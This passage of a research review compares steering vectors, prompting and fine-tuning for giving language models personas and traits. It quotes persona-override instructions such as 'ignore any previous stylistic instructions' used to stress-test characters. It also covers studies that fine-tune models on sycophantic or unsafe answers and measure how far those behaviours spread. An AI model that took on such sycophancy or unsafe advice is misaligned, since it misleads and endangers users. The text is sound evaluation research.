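Researchers usually choose a steering coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Hsu and colleagues tried 20 coefficients per task, scoring the answers with GPT-5 mini or an exact-match test. They trained LoRA and ReFT with one shared group of settings for all tasks and models, and used the loss to decide when to stop. Several of the trait studies had a similar imbalance. For example, Perin and colleagues searched for the best strength of their weight edit but listed no such search for the fine-tuned task vector.

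An additional experiment by Hsu and colleagues shows how much this help can matter. They kept the same steering vectors and ten examples but set the coefficient using the SFT loss instead of the evaluator. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 28 points, to 49.0% on Qwen and 46.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA would have led steering by at least 22 points on every model. They attribute the drop to the loss rewarding only the wording of the examples, whereas many different answers can satisfy an evaluator. LoRA relied on that narrower signal throughout.

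Searching for a good steering coefficient is legitimate if the search and the final test use different questions, as they did here. The problem is tuning steering without also tuning the fine-tuned baseline. In an invented example, an unmodified model scores 40 for warmth, and a steered model scores 79 after a search. A LoRA model scores 62, 81 or 74, depending on which of three learning rates is used. Steering then closes 177%, 95% or 115% of the gap between the unmodified model and the LoRA model.

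Tuning LoRA properly need not take long in studies of this size. On Qwen, the search for a steering coefficient took about an hour per task, while training CLAS took less than three minutes. A LoRA run on the same ten examples should take about as long as training CLAS. Twenty runs would take about an hour, and generating and scoring their answers would take roughly another hour.

### A fair protocol

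None of the comparisons of steering with SFT described so far meets all of the following conditions:

1. Every method gets the same data. If a steering vector uses contrastive prompts or a description of the trait, SFT should benefit from them too. The simplest way is to have the model answer the prompts that call for the trait, and then fine-tune it on the best answers.
2. Every method gets the same number of trials, scored in the same way on questions outside the test. Twenty steering coefficients could compete with four learning rates for LoRA, each tried at five strengths, since rescaling a finished adapter needs no further training. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the researchers should widen the range.
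3. The trait scores refer to equally coherent text. Researchers can increase each method's strength until the coherence score falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 85 out of 100, and compare trait scores there. A method that never falls that far can use its highest trait score.
4. A second judge, which played no part in choosing the settings, scores the final answers. A long search can find settings that exploit the first judge's quirks. People should also rate a sample.
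5. The researchers repeat everything with new random seeds and new samples of data. The data may matter more. Across four seeds, the standard deviation of Hsu and colleagues' LoRA averages was at most 1.3 points. When Mishra and colleagues drew five different sets of four examples, the standard deviation for SFT on single classification tasks ranged from 2 to 14 points. Steering needs the same treatment, with fresh contrastive prompts each time.
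6. The results include the unmodified model, with and without a good prompt. Readers can then calculate the share of the gap closed, and see whether either steering or training was worth the trouble.

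## What does fine-tuning still do better?

Most comparisons so far score a single answer to a neutral question, with nobody trying to change the model's manner. In normal use, people may argue with a model, ask it to drop its persona or raise topics that its developer never tested. The developer also needs to know what else changed along with the trait. Fine-tuning has some clear advantages here, though more often over steering vectors than over good prompts.

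### Holding a character under pressure

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. Their method is more elaborate than the usual SFT baseline:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
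2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the larger model's answers.
3. The small model, now partly in character, writes more training data itself. It produces 10,000 reflections, such as diary entries and biographies of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. One pass of SFT on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

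The two training sets contain about 14 million tokens per persona, far more than Feng and colleagues needed to extract a vector.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas would hold by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 user prompts. They tried eight of these instructions, and used a classifier to predict from each response which of the 11 personas the model had. They compared training with two alternatives: a system prompt containing the constitution, and a steering vector for each persona.

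On average across the three models, the fully trained versions kept their personas best, followed by versions that had only the DPO stage. With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering maintained personas much better than prompts on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen.

The prompts failed because the persona and the user's instruction to drop it both reach the model as text, and a model that follows instructions well will often follow the later one. After fine-tuning, the input contains no persona instruction for the user to cancel.

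The test was somewhat harder on prompts than on the other methods, since one of the eight instructions was to "ignore any previous stylistic instructions". Including it is reasonable if the developer worries that users will override the persona. But another instruction asked for "a neutral, natural tone and style", and a model that stays sarcastic after that request is ignoring its user. Persistence is an advantage only when the developer wants the persona to take priority over the user's requests.

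The classifier may also have been slightly biased towards training, because it learned to recognise the personas from the responses of all four methods, and two of the four were stages of the same training process.

Frising and Balcells found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode their steering vectors. Those vectors already had little influence on free text, whereas Maiya and colleagues steered most of the model's layers at once, so steering strength probably explains the difference between their results.

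In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual helpful manner. The trained model then had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". The score is F1, which combines two kinds of classifier accuracy and has a maximum of 1:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Models trained with only the DPO stage tended to slip back into the manner of the previous answer, and the second stage corrected most of this. Maiya and colleagues credit the self-written transcripts, but the second stage also more than doubled the training data, and they did not try adding the same amount of ordinary data instead. The test shows that the training recipe matters, but it included no prompted or steered models, so it doesn't show how far training is ahead of those methods.

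### Coherence and exaggeration

Maiya and colleagues also asked GLM 4.5 Air to choose the more coherent of two in-character responses. They kept only the judgements that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fully trained model won, with the standard error:

| Full training against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
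| System prompt | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

Training clearly won every comparison except the one against the prompt on Gemma, which was close to even. These results call for some caution because the judge model also wrote the preferred answers for the DPO stage. It may favour text that resembles its own, which the trained models had learned to imitate. This can't easily explain the last row, though, because both sides of that comparison had trained on the judge's answers.

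The steering baseline was also fairly weak. Maiya and colleagues set its strength by hand, trying values until the three models gave similar responses, and settled on 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They fairly count this manual work as a drawback of steering, but it also means that nobody searched for the strength that best balanced persona and coherence. On Qwen, steering did badly at both. If the strength had only been too high, the persona should still have been strong, so the vectors themselves may have been poor.

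When the steered models failed, they often overdid the persona. When asked whether vaccines are just a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic replied in capital letters with a long chain of hyphenated adverbs, while the fine-tuned one made dry jokes about the user's research.

Steering vectors seem to strengthen extreme or undesirable traits more than traits a model already shows. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two models and measures how much each trait's score changes, on average over the tested layers, when the steering coefficient goes from 0 to 2.5. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest gains were for hyperbolic (42.3 points), impolite (40.8), rigid about protocol (39.3) and hallucinating (38.6). The scores for respectful and dependable, which the paper describes as traits the model already shows by default,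 fell by 1.6 and 0.5 points. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* explains its small gains in openness in the same way. A benchmark made up of extreme or undesirable traits will therefore make steering look more powerful than it would be for making a customer service model slightly more courteous.

General ability mostly survived the character training. For the loving persona and for one devoted to human flourishing, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about three points of the original on all three models. Maiya and colleagues report a larger drop in Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy, from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, which is several times the standard error. Yet they say that the only notable losses came from the malicious persona, whose constitution encourages subtly misleading answers. They did not test the prompted or steered models on these benchmarks.

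### Characters that depend on knowledge

The type of persona also matters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering with a short prompt ("You are", followed by a description) on 50 behaviours. Both methods used Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100:

| | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
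| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than the prompt on dispositions and much worse on characters. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts an identity requires.

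A prompt with the person's name brought out the facts, so the model clearly had them. The difficulty is more likely that each question calls for different facts. Someone playing Marie Curie has to mention radium in one answer and her Polish childhood in another, but a steering vector adds the same numbers every time. Kunda and colleagues' constant vectors may have worked poorly on analogies for the same reason.

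Fine-tuning would therefore likely beat steering on such characters, but Bas and Novak list it as a third method and report results only for prompting and steering. The closest evidence comes from image models, where Meral and colleagues found that LoRA reproduced unfamiliar faces more accurately than constant vectors did. A developer would hardly need training for famous people, since prompting scored 89.1. Training makes more sense for an invented character with a long history, or one whose background would take up too much of every prompt.

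Steered responses were also much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones in this study. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (the second was a GPT-4 model). Bas and Novak averaged "across all trials", and they tried coefficients from 1 to 20. If the averages include all of those coefficients, a developer who chose a good one would get considerably better results, because trait scores usually peaked at low or moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient rose.

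It was hard to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. How much the contrastive examples differed had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.05 across the 50 behaviours). More examples helped. For a vegan persona, vectors from small data sets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the coefficient rose. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, and some of the characters might have responded better at other layers.

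### Resisting a plausible conclusion

Some dispositions affect how a model reasons as well as how it sounds. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, if everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, then dolphins live in the desert. The argument is valid, but models often reject it because the conclusion is false.

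Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of reducing this bias. They scored each model by its accuracy, reduced in proportion to the bias:

score = accuracy × (1 − |accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict|)

If a model gets 90% right when logic and belief agree and 50% right when they conflict, its overall accuracy on a balanced test is 70%. The gap is 40 points, so its score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4), or 42%.

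The first method was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking the model to reason step by step. The second was SFT with a variant of LoRA. The third was a form of steering that requires training. For each steered layer, a small trained network takes the activation for an argument about dolphins and predicts what the activation would be if letters replaced the nouns ("All A are B"). The program then blends this prediction into the residual stream.

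The table averages the scores for the three models with complete results (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B):

| | Unmodified | Chain of thought | Steering | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.3% | 62.0% | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Six widely used languages | 38.9% | 50.1% | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 49.9% | 52.9% | 63.8% | 66.9% |

The two trained methods, steering and SFT, scored far above the prompt and close to each other. Steering's lead in English comes entirely from Mistral, where it scored 96.1% and SFT scored 88.1%. SFT did slightly better in the other languages. The paper's averages for those languages suggest the opposite because they cover six models for steering but only three for SFT. The differences are small, and Maraia and colleagues ran SFT on only one of the three data splits they used for steering.

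Prompting usually works well for controlling a model's manner, but this result is an exception. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't stop it from being swayed by a believable conclusion, since the bias can affect each step. A different prompt might do better, such as one that tells the model to replace the nouns with letters first. The study also concerns a skill as much as a disposition, and it provides little evidence about extracted vectors, which it did not test.

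### Side effects for a given amount of control

A fair comparison of side effects has to take into account how much of the target behaviour each method produces, because a very weak vector does no harm. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a test suite around this trade-off. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts like those in AxBench. They measured how clearly each concept appeared, and 11 kinds of side effect covering relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and safety. To combine these, they rescaled every measure so that higher is better and took the average loss:

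side effects = (1/11) Σₖ (unmodifiedₖ − modifiedₖ) / rangeₖ

The best-known version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM* steers every layer. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but it also lowered the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their range (a result of 0.12).

On both models, no other steering method, including fine-tuning with LoRA or full SFT, expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt while also causing fewer side effects. This result depends little on how the 11 measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When a few measures carried most of the weight, the figure was still 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

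Fine-tuning looks much better than an extracted vector. The next table gives results for the 2B model in English, with each rating on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall AxBench-style score remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
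| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| SFT, all weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| *Steer Like the LLM*, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

LoRA produced more than three times as much of the concept as difference in means, the usual training-free vector, while losing about the same amount of relevance and about a ninth as much fluency. It produced slightly more of the concept than the prompt did but lost nearly three times as much relevance. Full SFT lost the most relevance of any method in the table, although its figures come from only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods.

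Both forms of fine-tuning ran at a single strength, while the strength for most steering methods was chosen from 14 options. Scaling down the LoRA update might have preserved more relevance. The extracted vectors needed less data, but this advantage is limited because their full effect is so small. Difference in means kept a fairly large share of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA needed many more to approach its full effect.

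As in AxBench, many of the concepts are topics rather than traits, so the table is better evidence about side effects in general than about those of making a model warmer or blunter. On traits, Perin and colleagues' training-free edits did about as little damage as task vectors.

### Changing one trait at a time

Steering can also change a trait that the developer meant to leave alone. Feng and colleagues reported that such changes were small for the few combinations of vectors they tested. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found much larger ones. They made a vector for each of the Big Five traits and steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down along each vector. GPT-4o-mini then rated all five traits from 1 to 5. The shift in a trait is its rating when the model is steered up along a vector minus its rating when the model is steered down along the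 same vector, so the largest possible shift is 4 points.

Overlap between the vectors could cause such shifts, and an obvious remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Turning each of them away from the other by about 18 degrees makes them orthogonal while changing both equally. Bhandari and colleagues did the equivalent for all five vectors at once. These are the results for Llama, with the most affected other trait in brackets:

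| Steered trait | Original: own shift | Original: largest other shift | Orthogonal: own shift | Orthogonal: largest other shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
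| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Making the vectors orthogonal hardly helped. The largest unintended shift fell from an average of 3.1 points to 2.9, while the intended shift stayed at 3.1. On Ministral, the largest unintended shift fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and the intended shift fell from about 2.4 to 2.3.

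Making the vectors orthogonal also appears to have reduced fluency. With the original vectors, fluency was 5.0 when openness was steered up and 3.8 when it was steered down, compared with about 4.4 and 2.8 with the orthogonal vectors. Bhandari and colleagues took the original figures from their earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may explain some of the drop.

Orthogonal vectors can still have overlapping effects because the layers after the steered one are nonlinear and can turn two separate changes into similar behaviour. Traits also occur together in the text models learn from. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that their vectors moved the model along a broad social dimension, with open, conscientious, outgoing and agreeable at one end and neurotic at the other. Some of the overlap may come from the judge, which could easily rate a cheerful answer as friendly, curious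 and calm. Steering from one extreme to the other will also produce larger side effects than a mild adjustment.

The experiment did not include a fine-tuned model, so the overlap between extraversion and agreeableness is not evidence that fine-tuning does better. A developer could separate the two traits by writing training examples that are outgoing and blunt, but could also put that combination into the contrastive prompts for a vector. If the overlap comes from the model's original training or from the judge, fine-tuning would have to overcome it too.

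### When a trained trait spreads

LoRA's effect depends on the input, so it could in principle teach a model to show a trait on some topics and not on others, but trained traits often spread well beyond the topic of the training examples. This spread is useful when a developer wants the model to have the same character on every topic, but risky when the examples contain something undesirable.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far this spread goes. They fine-tuned five models on either unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, or sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They checked how often the same behaviour appeared in answers on other topics, such as cooking, home repairs and finance.

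The two rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. In an invented example with a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of home-repair questions. If the medical rate fell to 50%, the home-repair rate would fall to 31%.

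For each pair of topics, roughly the same line fitted all five models, with an R² of about 0.9 or higher when the researchers fitted them together. The line was less reliable for predicting a model left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. In some exceptions, the behaviour also spread much less. For example, when the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, the slope b was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

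Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports. But in Turner's experiment, sycophancy learned from multiple-choice questions barely carried over to free text. The format of the training examples may therefore limit how far a trait spreads more than their topic does.

The usual ways of making training gentler did not confine the trait to the training topic. A lower learning rate, fewer training steps or more weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) mostly moved a model down the same line, weakening the trait on the training topic as well as elsewhere. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA also made little difference, changing the slope by at most 0.13 on Qwen2.5-14B.

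Steering offered no obvious way to limit the spread. Mukherjee and colleagues extracted vectors from a model fine-tuned to give unsafe medical advice and added them to the original Qwen2.5-14B. The vectors had the strongest effect in the middle layers, but the relation between the two rates was noisy and showed no consistent trend from early to late layers. A developer who wants the trait on only some topics would have to switch the vector on and off.

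Training only the last three layers was better at limiting unsafe answers to the training topic. It gave a lower slope than training only the first three layers for all ten pairs of topics. On Qwen2.5-14B, it also gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning, typically by 0.28. Once a model had learned the behaviour well on the training topic, a lower slope meant fewer unsafe answers on other topics for the same rate of unsafe answers on the training topic. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread to every topic tested.
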